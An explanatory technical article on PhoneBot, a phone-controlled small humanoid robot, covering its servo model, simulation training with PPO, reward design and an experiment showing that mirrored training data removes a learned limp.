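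The servos have a safety function, the Bus Watchdog, which stops them if nothing arrives on their cable for a set time between 20 milliseconds and about 2.5 seconds. It is off by default. If switched on, it would detect a failed board but could miss a failed Wi-Fi link, because the board might keep sending the servos requests for their angles. Stopping is also less useful for a biped than for other robots. The driver software on the four-legged *SLIM* robot stopped it automatically when the network failed, which prevented damage in most cases. But a humanoid has to keep balancing, so *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* recommends a controller on the robot that can take over.

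This would be difficult to add to PhoneBot. A small walking network might run on the single-board computer, but the robot's only tilt sensor is in the phone, so the board couldn't read it when the link is broken. The board would need its own IMU, one of the parts the phone was meant to replace. It would be simpler to use a cable with phones that support one and keep Wi-Fi for the rest.

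## How the robot was trained in simulation

Hou and colleagues trained PhoneBot's policies in MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. MuJoCo is a physics simulator common in robotics research. The simulator calculates the forces from gravity, the floor and the 13 servos, moves each part of the robot a tiny distance and repeats the calculation. The weights and lengths of the parts are fairly easy to enter correctly, but the servos are harder to model because the torque they can supply depends on their speed and the direction of the load.

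### Why weak motors need an accurate model

A simple simulation treats a servo as a spring that pulls the joint towards its target with no limit on torque. This causes little error if the real motor is much stronger than walking requires, but PhoneBot's servos are not. The 1.8 kg robot weighs 17.7 N, so a joint limited to 0.93 N·m can hold that weight only if it acts within about 5.3 cm of the joint. A deep knee bend on one leg could exceed that distance.

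In *ToddlerBot*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the torque their small Stanford University humanoid would need by scaling down measurements of people in proportion to height times mass. For the most demanding activities they considered, such as running and climbing slopes, ToddlerBot would need 2.35 N·m at the knee and 2.66 N·m at the ankle. The same rule gives about 1.3 and 1.5 N·m for PhoneBot. Its servos cannot supply that much torque while speeding up a joint, so training could not make it run like a person.

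Reinforcement learning raises the reward in any way the simulation allows, including ways that are impossible for a real robot. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) describes a one-legged robot that learned to do flips. When the simulation left out the motors' loss of torque at high speed, the policy learned to rely on combinations of torque and speed that the real motors could not reach.

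Besides servos, the simulated contact between feet and floor can cause such errors. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) reported that some early policies for their four-legged robot earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the feet, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. They fixed this by changing how the simulated feet and floor pressed against each other.

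### From a target angle to a torque

The formulas below measure angles in radians. One radian (rad) is about 57 degrees.

The simulator first turns the policy's correction for each joint into a target. The "home" angle is the joint's angle in the standing pose:

target = home angle + correction + offset

It then limits the target to the joint's range. The offset is a random error of up to 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees) in either direction. It stays the same for a whole episode, which is one simulated attempt at the task. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), about a two-legged entertainment robot, uses a similar offset to allow for imperfect joint calibration.

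The servo responds to the target like a spring combined with a damper, the device that stops a door from slamming:

requested torque = 4.0 × (target − angle) − 0.162 × speed

The stiffness is 4.0 N·m per radian. At a standstill, the commanded torque reaches its maximum of 0.93 N·m at a position error of 0.23 rad (13 degrees), and a larger error does not increase it.

When a load forces a joint away from its target, as when the knee sinks under the body's weight after a step, engineers say the load is back-driving the motor. Friction in the gears helps the servo resist, so the model triples the joint's stiffness to 12 N·m/rad. Before damping, a joint pushed 0.1 rad from its target then resists with 1.2 N·m instead of 0.4.

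Next comes the limit on torque that speeds the joint up. It stays at 0.93 N·m up to 2.0 rad/s and then falls in a straight line to 0.08 N·m at 5.97 rad/s, the servo's speed with no load. Between those speeds:

limit = 0.93 − 0.214 × (speed − 2.0)

The limit falls because a turning motor also acts as a generator. It produces a voltage that opposes the battery, which leaves less current to drive the motor.

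Suppose a joint is 0.4 rad short of its target and moving towards it at 3 rad/s. The spring and damper terms give 4.0 × 0.4 − 0.162 × 3 = 1.11 N·m, but the limit at that speed is about 0.72 N·m. Without the limit, the simulated joint would receive 56 percent more torque than the servo can supply according to the model. At 5 rad/s, the limit would be 0.29 N·m.

The limit on braking torque is higher, at 1.4 N·m for any speed, because friction and losses in the gears help slow the joint. The servo can therefore resist a falling body better than it can lift one. If a joint is turning faster than 5.97 rad/s and the policy commands more speed, the model applies the full braking torque.

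MuJoCo then subtracts 0.069 N·m for friction and a very small amount that grows with speed. In the example, about 0.64 N·m remains to move the joint.

The last step affects only the joint angle that the policy receives. Gear teeth never fit together perfectly, and the resulting looseness is called play, or backlash. The load pushes the gears to one side of the gap, so the position sensor gives a slightly wrong angle:

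measured angle = true angle + ½ × play × tanh(torque ÷ 0.1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With 0.06 rad of play and a torque of 0.3 N·m, the measured angle is off by almost the maximum of 0.03 rad (1.7 degrees). The formula reproduces this error but not the slight wobble that loose gears cause in a real leg.

### Where the numbers come from

Hou and colleagues used ToddlerBot's servo model as their reference. To make that model, Shi and colleagues built a test stand that turned a servo at constant speed while a sensor measured its resistance. They plotted the resistance against speed to find the friction and damping. They also let each servo spin freely, cut its power and calculated its inertia, or resistance to changes in speed, from how it slowed down. Finally, they sent the servos a signal that swung back and forth at a changing rate, and adjusted nine values until the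 simulated movement matched the real movement with an average error of 1.3 degrees.

ToddlerBot uses the 2XL430, a close relative of PhoneBot's XL430. The values for the two robots are almost the same.

| Quantity | PhoneBot (XL430) | ToddlerBot (2XL430) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest torque for speeding up (N·m) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Speed at which this torque begins to fall (rad/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No-load speed (rad/s) | 5.97 | 5.97 |
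| Torque left at no-load speed (N·m) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Braking torque (N·m) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Damping with the power on (N·m·s/rad) | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| Friction (N·m) | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| Inertia of the rotor, felt at the joint (kg·m²) | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |

The factor of 3 for back-driving and the conversion from the servo's own stiffness setting to N·m per radian also match ToddlerBot's. Hou and colleagues do not describe measuring PhoneBot's servos.

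Part of the model is older than ToddlerBot. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* already used a torque limit that falls with speed and the same formula for gear play. The robot in that paper operated for about 10 hours at public events without falling, although its leg motors were stronger.

ToddlerBot walked with its model too, but its legs also have stronger servos, with stall torques of up to 3.0 N·m at the knee. The 2XL430 servos are in its arms, where they carried substantial loads during push-ups and pull-ups that Shi and colleagues had designed in simulation. ToddlerBot's results therefore support the form of the model for walking, but they support PhoneBot's particular values mainly for arm movements.

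### How well the servo model is supported

Hou and colleagues did not train a policy without the torque limits for comparison, so it is unclear how much the limits helped PhoneBot. Experiments on other machines support most parts of the model.

The best evidence for including friction and inertia comes from *Around the World* (2026), a paper about a 270-gram four-legged robot with small DYNAMIXEL XL330 servos. With only the manufacturer's settings, the simulated joint was off by about 0.49 rad (28 degrees). After the researchers fitted stiffness, damping, friction and inertia to recorded movements, the error fell below 0.03 rad. The improvement is so large partly because the first simulation left out friction and rotor inertia. The error was just as small for another XL330 that they had not used in the fitting, which supports PhoneBot's use of one set of values for all 13 servos.

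Because of the gearing, the motor's rotor adds more inertia to a joint than its size suggests. *Booster Lab* (2026), on training a larger humanoid, calculates this added inertia by multiplying the rotor's own inertia by the square of the gear ratio. PhoneBot's servo has a ratio of 258.5 to 1, which magnifies the rotor's inertia about 67,000 times. The joint is then as hard to accelerate as if it carried an extra 830-gram weight, nearly half the robot's mass, 10 cm from its axis. A simulation that left this out would let the legs change direction far too easily.

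The back-driving rule is cruder. Real gears lose different amounts of energy when they drive a load and when a load drives them, and *ZEST* (2026) used a separate efficiency for each case to simulate a four-legged robot doing repeated backflips. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, found that friction also rises with load, because the gear teeth press harder against each other. They compared MuJoCo's simple friction formula with more detailed ones on two other DYNAMIXEL models, and the best formula reduced simulation error by a factor of 2.9 for the MX-64 and 2.0 for the MX-106. PhoneBot uses the simple formula, and its tripled stiffness can imitate only part of load's effect.

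The stiffness of 4.0 N·m per radian is the least certain value. Lupu and colleagues placed one leg of their robot on a kitchen scale, bent the joint in steps of 0.1 rad and measured the force. They obtained about 19.5 N·m per radian, nearly five times as much, for the XL430-W250 servo that PhoneBot also uses. The two values may be compatible, because a servo's stiffness depends on its settings, which Lupu and colleagues do not give. If they back-drove the joint by pushing on it, their result should be compared with PhoneBot's tripled value of 12. Builders would benefit from repeating the kitchen-scale test, which needs no special equipment.

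Fitting the whole model to a particular robot can also be quick. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a method that uses about 20 seconds of joint angles from a legged robot moving its legs in the air. PhoneBot's servos already report their angles. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) also used recorded movements to model a motor with a high gear ratio and no torque sensor. The model's average position error was 0.0075 radians, compared with 0.0142 for a model trained on data from a test stand.

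The opposite approach makes the real servo behave like the simulated one. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) replaced the servos' factory control software with a controller designed to follow a chosen model, and tested it on a walking humanoid with DYNAMIXEL PH54 servos. PhoneBot keeps the factory position control, which makes the robot easier to copy but means the simulation has to account for every quirk of the servo.

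#### What the model leaves out

PhoneBot's servo model doesn't simulate temperature, so a simulated servo can supply 0.93 N·m for as long as the policy requires. Lupu and colleagues list the XL430's nominal torque as 0.28 N·m, which they treat as the torque it can sustain. At that torque, one joint could hold PhoneBot's whole weight at most 1.6 cm from its axis.

The UCLA team also built a cheaper version of the robot with XL430 servos. They estimated that its knees needed 0.54 N·m of torque while walking, nearly twice the nominal torque, and the servos gave repeated overheating warnings. In a stress test with a heavy load, one knee servo reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. Adding heat sinks barely helped, probably because the servo has a plastic case.

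Heat can affect balance well before a servo shuts down. ToddlerBot's longest run of stepping in place without a fall was 19 minutes. Shi and colleagues observed that it fell more often as its motors warmed up, because the hot motors no longer behaved like the simulated ones used in training. They wrote that their motor model doesn't account for temperature and is less accurate near the motors' limits. PhoneBot is likely to work near those limits more often than ToddlerBot.

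### Varying the robot during training

No set of simulation values is exactly right, so Hou and colleagues changed them from one episode to the next, a technique called domain randomization. A policy trained on many slightly different robots is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them.

| Property | Range during training |
|---|---|
| Offset of the target angle | Up to 2.9 degrees either way |
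| Gear play | 1.1 to 5.7 degrees |
| Stiffness | 2.8 to 5.2 N·m/rad |
| Highest torque for speeding up | 0.70 to 1.02 N·m |
| Braking torque | 1.05 to 1.54 N·m |
| No-load speed | 5.4 to 6.6 rad/s |
| Extra stiffness when back-driven | 1.5 to 4.5 times |

The torque limits range from 25 percent below their normal values to only 10 percent above, so the policy trained more often with a weak robot than with a strong one, a sensible precaution for a robot that runs on a battery. At 9 volts, the servo's stall torque is about 71 percent of its value at 11.1 volts, just below the 75 percent minimum used in training. A motor's top speed also falls roughly in line with its voltage, so it would be about 19 percent lower at 9 volts, but the training covered a reduction of only 10 percent. A nearly empty battery could therefore make the servos slower than any in the simulation.

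The range for gear play, by contrast, looks generous. Shi and colleagues put the play in ToddlerBot's DYNAMIXEL servos at about a quarter of a degree, less than a quarter of the smallest amount used in PhoneBot's training. The extra allowance may help with other errors, such as bending in the parts between the servos.

Besides delays, the training included noisy sensor readings and pushes, again of unstated size. To measure the delay, a builder could copy the method in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which used a robot hand with 16 servos. The researchers played the same movement on the real hand and in simulation, then shifted one recording in time until it lined up with the other. This gave them the delays in the commands and in the joint readings. On PhoneBot, the test would include the delay from the Wi-Fi link, but a single average would not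 capture the link's occasional long delays.

Other robots have walked after similar training. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies in MJX with domain randomization and ran them on three humanoids. Training on two graphics cards for flat ground took less than 15 minutes for one robot and less than 30 for the other two. All three walked at the requested speeds indoors, but the evidence for this is mostly video, and the robots have much stronger motors than PhoneBot.

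The Open Duck Mini V2, a small, low-cost biped with a public design, is closer to PhoneBot in price. In *EmoLo*, Kobayashi trained a policy for it in simulation with sensor noise, delays, pushes and a limit on how fast the motor targets could change. The policy then ran on the physical robot without further training. Each trial was only 5 seconds of walking straight ahead, so the results show that the method can work on a cheap biped but give little evidence of how often the robot falls.

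A policy trained in a carefully adjusted simulation may still not work on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues trained 6,912 policies for their four-legged robot with different training settings and picked 11 to try on the real robot.

### The actor and the critic

Hou and colleagues trained the walking policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. It uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself and chooses the movements, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation.

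During training, the actor gives an average and a spread for each of its 13 outputs, and the program picks a value at random from around the average so that the robot tries new movements. If the critic predicted a future reward of 10 and the robot received 12, the chosen movement has an "advantage" of 2. Training makes movements that did better than predicted more likely in similar situations, and those that did worse less likely.

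A single lucky episode could change the actor too much, and the next batch of robots would then all walk badly. PPO guards against this with a limit. Let r be the new probability of a movement divided by its old probability, and let A be its advantage. Training raises the average of the smaller of these two numbers:

r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for ToddlerBot, so making a good movement more likely improves the score only up to a 20 percent increase in each update. Hou and colleagues do not give their setting.

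The actor receives only the 52 numbers available on the physical robot. The critic receives those and 68 more. Some of the 68 are noise-free copies of sensor readings, and others are values that only the simulator can supply, such as the body's true speed and height, the torque in each servo, the speed of each foot, and whether each foot is touching the floor.

These facts help because the 52 numbers, which include the joint angles and tilt, can be the same whether a foot is standing firmly or starting to slide. A critic that could not tell these situations apart would predict something in between. The actor would then get credit for a good movement when the foot merely happened to grip. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved that extra information removes this source of error from a guarantee on how well training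 works. Their proof covers a simpler critic than a neural network and a different training method from PPO. It gives a reason to expect the extra inputs to help PhoneBot but does not show by how much.

The critic does not need complete information about the simulated robot. PhoneBot's critic, for example, does not receive the motor strength that the program picked for the episode. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) showed that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the simulation's state without biasing the actor's training. Some signals are more useful than others, and in the paper's experiments a few well-chosen ones did as well as the full state or better.

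After training, the phone needs only the actor. Training used the critic's predictions to adjust the actor's connections, but the actor calculates its outputs without those predictions. The critic can therefore be deleted, along with the 68 inputs that no real sensor provides.

The actor never receives the robot's forward speed, which the phone's motion sensor cannot measure directly. It has to produce the requested speed from the stride timing and the movements of the robot's joints. If a slippery floor makes PhoneBot walk more slowly than in simulation, the actor cannot directly detect the shortfall and correct it.

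### What the reward pays for

The actor outputs new corrections 50 times a second, both in simulation and on the robot. In each training episode, the simulated robot receives random commands to move forwards, backwards or sideways at up to 0.5 m/s and to turn at up to 1 rad/s. One command in ten is to stand still.

After every cycle, the program adds up 27 weighted reward terms, which are positive to reward a behavior or negative to penalize it. The main terms fall into four groups.

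| Purpose | Main terms and their weights |
|---|---|
| Follow the command | Match the requested speed (4.0); match the requested turning rate (4.0) |
| Lift and place the feet | Keep each foot in the air for more than 0.2 seconds (10.0); follow a schedule of foot heights that peaks at 3 cm (1.2 and 1.5); do not slide a foot on the floor (−10.0); keep the soles parallel to the floor (−5.0) |
| Spare the motors | Use little torque (−0.1 and −1.0); stay below 80 percent of the torque limit (−2.0); avoid abrupt changes in the commands (−0.2) |
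| Stay upright | Do not fall (0.5); do not tilt (−10.0); stay near the standing pose (−1.5) |

The weights alone do not show how much each term matters, because the quantities they multiply differ in size. The term for speed is:

4 × exp(−(speed error)² ÷ 0.1)

If the command is 0.5 m/s and the robot walks at 0.3 m/s, the error is 0.2 and the term is 4 × exp(−0.04 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.7. The term is 4 for perfect tracking and about 0.3 for standing still. Because the reward rises smoothly, a robot that shuffles forward slowly gets more than one that stands still, so training can improve the walk gradually. The program multiplies the sum of all terms by 0.02 seconds, the length of a cycle, before adding the result to the episode's total.

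The penalty for tilting has a weight of −10, but small leans lose few points. A lean of 10 degrees loses about 0.3 points, and a lean of 20 degrees loses about 1.2. The robot can therefore lean briefly to keep up with a command without losing much, but a constant lean adds up to a large penalty.

The penalty for using more than 80 percent of the available torque accounts for the limit falling as a joint moves faster. A torque of 0.72 N·m is 77 percent of the limit when the joint is still, so it incurs no penalty. At 3 rad/s, the same torque is the whole limit and incurs the full penalty. The program averages the penalty over all 13 joints, so one servo at its limit lowers the reward by only about 0.15 points. This is small next to the 4 points for speed, so the policy can still overload one knee if this makes the robot faster. Hou and colleagues found that the robot tended to put most of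 its load on one leg, and they countered this by adding mirrored copies of the movements to the training data.

Many of the foot terms are there to prevent shuffling. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* reports that a policy trained mainly to match the requested speed learned to shuffle its feet rapidly. It describes penalties for low or sliding feet as the usual remedy, but says they are tedious to adjust and the gait still looks unnatural. The robot in that paper was rewarded for imitating movements that animators had designed. ToddlerBot also imitated a reference walk, which Shi and colleagues calculated from a formula. PhoneBot's reward has a schedule for the height of the feet but no complete walk to imitate, so builders don't have to design one, but they do have to balance many weights against each other.

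"Forward" in the speed term means the direction the phone faces, because the program measures speed relative to the phone's motion sensor. The torso joint can turn the phone away from the hips, so a robot with its phone turned to the left would have to walk partly sideways to go "forward". The penalty for leaving the standing pose makes this unlikely during ordinary walking.

### Standing up and aiming the camera

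The stand-up and camera-heading policies use the same servo model, 13 outputs and division of information between actor and critic, but have different rewards.

The stand-up policy has to raise the body to a height of 28.2 cm. The robot could fold its legs into the standing pose while still lying on the floor, so Hou and colleagues made the reward terms for matching that pose very small. If the joints are on average 1 rad away from the standing pose, correcting all of them earns at most about 0.03 points. Raising the body by 20 cm towards its target earns 1.5 points from one of the height terms alone, and other terms reward moving upwards and becoming upright.

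Another bonus is the product of separate scores for height, uprightness, pose and stillness, so it is close to zero if any one score is. A robot on the floor therefore gets almost none of this bonus for a good pose. The reward for moving upwards fades over the last 2 cm, which discourages the robot from jumping past its standing height. The penalties for abrupt commands and sliding feet are larger when the robot is nearly upright, because on the floor it may need quick, large movements and has little balance to lose.

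For the heading policy, the three inputs that normally hold the requested speeds instead describe how far the camera still has to turn to face its target. Two of them are the sine and cosine of the horizontal angle, because a single angle in degrees would have very different values, such as 179 and −179, for almost the same direction. The third is the vertical angle.

The policy normally keeps both feet planted and turns the phone with the torso joint. When the target is beyond the 55-degree limit, a fixed rule starts the stride timing, and the feet turn the body until the angle between the pelvis and the target falls below 30 degrees. For a target 70 degrees to the left, the feet turn the pelvis by about 40 degrees and the torso joint covers the remaining 30.

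Hou and colleagues explain that the robot should step only when the torso joint cannot finish the turn. The joint can turn 90 degrees, so the 55-degree limit leaves 35 degrees in reserve in case a person keeps moving while the feet catch up. The robot loses 0.5 points for stepping and misses out on up to 4 points that it would earn for staying in place. This scoring favours finishing the turn quickly and standing still again, which also gives the camera a steadier view.

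## The experiment on mirrored training data

When Hou and colleagues trained PhoneBot without mirrored data, the simulated robot walked with a limp. Its left foot stayed in front, its right foot stayed behind, and the right leg carried most of the load. They removed the limp by adding a left-right mirrored copy of each movement to the training data, a technique called sagittal mirroring. To measure the effect, they trained one set of policies with mirroring and another without it.

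### Why a symmetric robot can limp

PhoneBot's legs are mirror images of each other, so every gait has a mirrored version that earns the same reward. Training can still produce an uneven gait, with a limp on either leg.

Chance probably determines which side the robot favors. The network starts with random connections, so the robot may stay up slightly longer when it leans on its right leg. Training makes that movement more likely, and the robot then gets more practice with the right leg than with the left. In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) observed that once an asymmetry appears, further training tends to magnify it.

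The limp can become a local optimum, a gait that any small change makes worse even though a better one exists. To walk evenly, the robot would have to put more weight on a leg it has hardly practised with, and it would fall more often at first.

Hou and colleagues connect the problem with weak motors, but it also occurs on other robots. In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024), Su, Huang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to stand up and turn on two legs. With ordinary training, it kept one foot ahead of the other to stay balanced. The right foot was in front in two of the three runs and the left in the third, as one would expect if the side is random.

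### How the mirroring works

If the user tells PhoneBot to walk forward at 0.3 m/s and left at 0.1 m/s while turning left at 0.5 rad/s, its mirror image would walk forward at the same speed but move and turn to the right. The command (0.3, 0.1, 0.5) therefore becomes (0.3, −0.1, −0.5). The other inputs to the walking policy follow similar rules.

| Input | Change in the mirrored copy |
|---|---|
| Requested speeds (forward, sideways, turning) | Sideways and turning speeds change sign |
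| Direction of gravity (forward, sideways, up) | Sideways part changes sign |
| Speed of rotation (roll, pitch, yaw) | Roll and yaw change sign |
| Leg joints (angle, speed, previous output) | Left and right legs trade places, and every sign changes |
| Torso joint (angle, speed, previous output) | Sign changes |
| Stride timing | Left and right feet trade places |

The knee angles change sign in the mirrored data because the design files define the joint axes so that the same bend has opposite signs on the two legs. A right knee at 30 degrees becomes a left knee at −30 degrees, which is equally bent. The hip pitch joints also show this, with a range of −90 to 123 degrees on the right leg and −123 to 90 on the left.

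The program mirrors the policy's 13 outputs in the same way. If the robot tips left and catches itself with its left leg, the actor also gets an example of tipping right and catching itself with the right leg. The simulator doesn't have to calculate extra physics for this.

PPO uses the ratio of a movement's new probability to its old one. A limping policy may almost never choose the mirrored movement, so the old probability can be close to zero and the ratio very large. Mittal and colleagues found that this made training unstable, and fixed it by using the original movement's old probability for the mirrored copy too. Hou and colleagues mirror the policy's whole range of likely outputs along with the movement, which should have the same effect.

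Mittal and colleagues also found that mirrored data works best when the network starts with small random weights, because its outputs are then nearly the same for both sides. On a simple balancing task, larger starting weights led to lower rewards and less symmetric behavior. Adding mirroring to a policy that already makes a robot limp may therefore give a worse result than Hou and colleagues got by training from scratch.

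### Why only the actor learns from the copies

The critic, which estimates future reward during training, learns only from the original simulated movements. The program calculates the advantage of each original movement and gives its mirrored copy the same advantage.

Hou and colleagues left the mirrored copies out of the critic's training because some of the critic's inputs use the fixed directions of the simulated world. The mirror plane turns with the robot's body, so mirroring these inputs requires the robot's heading, which the critic's inputs do not include. The heading is available in the simulator, so it should be possible to convert these inputs to directions relative to the robot. It should also be possible to leave them out.

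There is some evidence that a symmetric critic helps. Su and colleagues trained their critic on mirrored samples too, so that it would give mirrored situations nearly equal values and guide the actor accordingly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested the critic's contribution on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025). They compared networks whose structure forces exact symmetry with an ordinary policy and with one that had a mirror loss, a penalty for reacting differently to mirrored situations.

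| Training method | Average speed error (cm/s) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 |
| Mirror loss | 13.9 |
| Symmetric actor, ordinary critic | 11.1 |
| Symmetric actor and critic | 9.9 |

A symmetric actor alone gave most of the improvement. Making the critic symmetric too lowered the error by another 11 percent. PhoneBot might benefit similarly, although training on mirrored data works differently from building symmetry into the network.

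### What the learning curves show

Hou and colleagues trained five policies with mirroring and five without it, using seeds 0 to 4 in each group. All ten trained from scratch on flat ground with the same servo model, inputs and reward. At regular points during training, the team ran each policy on 256 simulated robots and recorded the reward. The published curves cover the first 150 million control cycles and show the average reward of the five seeds in each group and how much the seeds differed.

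With mirroring, the total reward rose earlier and reached a higher level. The robots also learned sooner to match the requested speed and turning rate, and they fell less often. Results varied less across the five random seeds, so success depended less on chance.

The terms for the feet show that, without mirroring, policies from some seeds learned to lift the swinging foot, while others kept it near the floor and dragged it. The mirrored policies lifted their feet more consistently, followed the stride schedule more closely, slid less and kept their soles flatter.

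Mirroring did worse at first on one term, the penalty for abrupt changes in the commands. The penalty was larger with mirroring early in training but later fell below that of the other group. It may have been larger early on because the mirrored policies began to step sooner, and a robot that drags its feet needs smaller changes in its commands.

### Left-right balance after longer training

Hou and colleagues ran a separate test of whether the two legs share the work, because the reward curves do not measure this directly. They used policies that had trained for longer, and switched off the sensor noise, delays, gear play, joint offsets, pushes and random changes to the robot. Under each policy, the robot walked forward at 0.5 m/s for 20 seconds, with 1.5 strides per second, and then repeated the run with the stride timing of the left and right feet swapped. The team discarded the first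 second of each run.

| Measure | Without mirroring | With mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-angle asymmetry | 0.254 rad (14.6 degrees) | 0.003 rad (0.2 degrees) |
| Difference in torque between the legs | 0.205 | 0.034 |
| Difference in mechanical power between the legs | 0.339 | 0.040 |

These are averages over the five seeds. The test took place after 500 million cycles of training according to the paper's text, but after about 450 million according to the figure's caption. The discrepancy probably matters little, because both are about three times the length of the published learning curves.

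The torque and power differences are relative, but Hou and colleagues do not give the formula. If they divided the difference by the average of the two legs, a value of 0.205 means that one leg used about 23 percent more torque than the other. If they divided by the sum, the figure is about 52 percent. Even the smaller difference would matter for servos that overheat, because the heat in a motor's windings rises with roughly the square of its torque, so 23 percent more torque produces about 50 percent more heat.

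The joint-angle result is the most striking. It compares one run with the mirror image of the other, and the near-zero value shows that the policy responds to mirrored situations with mirrored movements. The result does not directly measure limping, because a policy that limped on its right leg in the first run and on its left leg in the second could still get a perfect score.

Hou and colleagues do not say whether they calculated the torque and power figures separately for each run or averaged the two runs first. Separate figures would be better evidence of an even gait, because averaging would hide a limp that changed sides. The researchers do report that the robot no longer depended on one supporting leg after they added mirroring.

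The test also covered only straight walking at the highest forward speed used in training. Testing left and right turns would be useful, since an uneven policy may turn better in one direction. When Su and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to turn on two legs, the ordinary policy's left and right turns followed visibly different paths.

### How strong the evidence is

This is the best-controlled experiment in the PhoneBot paper. The two groups were meant to differ in only one way, and each had five seeds, more than the three that Su and colleagues used. The gap in joint-angle asymmetry is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

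It is less clear why the mirrored policies learned faster. Each simulated cycle gave their actor two samples instead of one, so by the end of the curves it had trained on 300 million samples, compared with 150 million for the other group. Some of the advantage may have come from having more samples rather than from their symmetry. A third group with twice as many unmirrored samples per update would have separated the two effects.

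More data alone probably would not have fixed the limp, though. The policies without mirroring had trained on at least 450 million real samples by the time of the balance test, and they were still clearly uneven.

Hou and colleagues also did not compare mirroring with a mirror loss, a symmetric network or an extra reward for using both legs equally. Their results show that mirroring works better than doing nothing about symmetry, but not that it is the best remedy. The paper also does not describe how they chose the reward weights. If they tuned the weights with mirroring switched on, that could have favoured the policies trained with it.

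All these results come from simulation, where the two legs are exact mirror images. The team ran policies on the physical robot but did not measure how evenly its legs shared the work. Part of the test would be easy to repeat on the robot, because its servos already send their joint angles to the phone. A builder could record a minute of walking and compare the left leg's movements with the right leg's half a stride later.

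### Earlier experiments with symmetry

Mirroring was established before PhoneBot. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) added a mirror loss to the training of simulated characters with two, four and six legs. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (2019) instead added mirrored experience to the training of a simulated walker, the method Hou and colleagues later used.

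Researchers have disagreed about whether a mirror loss or mirrored data works better. In a 2019 comparison by Abdolhosseini and others on animated two-legged characters, a mirror loss was often more effective. Mittal and colleagues cite that comparison, but mirrored data worked better in their own experiments. When they trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to climb boxes in front of and behind it, mirrored data raised the average reward from 15.5 to 17.5 and reduced the difference in reward between equivalent directions from 1.02 to 0.12.

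They suggest that a mirror loss makes the two sides move more alike regardless of which side performs better. With mirrored data, a movement that earned a high reward on one side becomes more likely on both. They also adjusted the probability calculation for the mirrored copies, which might explain some of the disagreement with the earlier comparison.

The experiments by Su and colleagues are the closest precedent for PhoneBot, because they used PPO and mirrored data to train a robot to walk on two legs. They also tested a network with built-in symmetry. On a simulated slope, the ordinary policy slipped, sometimes stepped backwards, and covered only half the distance that the symmetric network did. Mirrored data produced much better steps than ordinary training, but the robot still sometimes dragged a foot.

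The policies ranked differently on the physical robot than in simulation. The ordinary policy could not turn on two legs without falling, although it had done so in simulation. The policy trained with mirrored data completed 90-degree turns in 9 of 10 trials and was steadier than the symmetric network. Su and colleagues think the policy trained with mirrored data was less affected by small differences between the robot's two sides.

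In the simulated turning task, mirrored data reduced the average heading error only from 0.265 to 0.259 rad, and the robot used about 7 percent more energy per unit of distance than with ordinary training. An even gait does not necessarily use less energy. Hou and colleagues did not report the total energy use of their two groups.

Later work has found benefits on other robots. *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025) reports that mirrored data raised the average reward for diagonal walking from 4.57 to 6.55, and that the improvement lasted to the end of training. Nie and colleagues found that with their ordinary policy, the G1 took steps averaging 13 cm with one foot and 25 cm with the other, much like PhoneBot's limp. Their symmetric network made the steps equal. A physical G1 also followed the requested directions more accurately with this network than with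 the other policies.

PhoneBot's experiment therefore confirms that a known remedy works on a new kind of robot. It adds a comparison of torque and power between the legs, which is especially relevant to a robot with weak servos.

### When mirroring can cause problems

A perfectly symmetric policy can have trouble taking its first step. If the robot stands with its feet level, its situation is the same as its mirror image, so the policy has to give both legs the same command and cannot lift only one foot. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) note in *Addressing imperfect symmetry* that such a robot could jump with both legs but would still be in a symmetric position afterwards, unless something disturbed it.

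*Echo in the Steps* (2026), about a humanoid that crosses obstacles, reports that a mirror loss alone could make the robot hop with both feet together. Adding a penalty for moving both legs in the same way fixed this. PhoneBot avoids the problem because its stride timing puts the two feet half a stride apart as soon as the user asks it to walk. When the robot stands still, both feet get the same timing, and the two legs need identical commands.

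Mirroring can also add a lot of computation for robots that use cameras. According to *SSR* (2026), the network must process another depth image and update another copy of its memory for every mirrored sample. *SSR* avoids this by mirroring the signals inside the network instead. PhoneBot's walking policy uses no images, so its mirrored samples add very little computation.

#### Robots whose two sides differ

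The larger risk is that the mirrored copy describes something that would not happen. If the left knee servo is weaker than the right, a strong push that works with the right leg may fail with the left, but mirroring would still give the left push full credit. Abreu and colleagues tested such differences on a simulated four-legged robot by making some motors weaker or some feet heavier. They pointed out that such a robot may need different commands on each side to walk straight, and developed a method that learns the correction during training.

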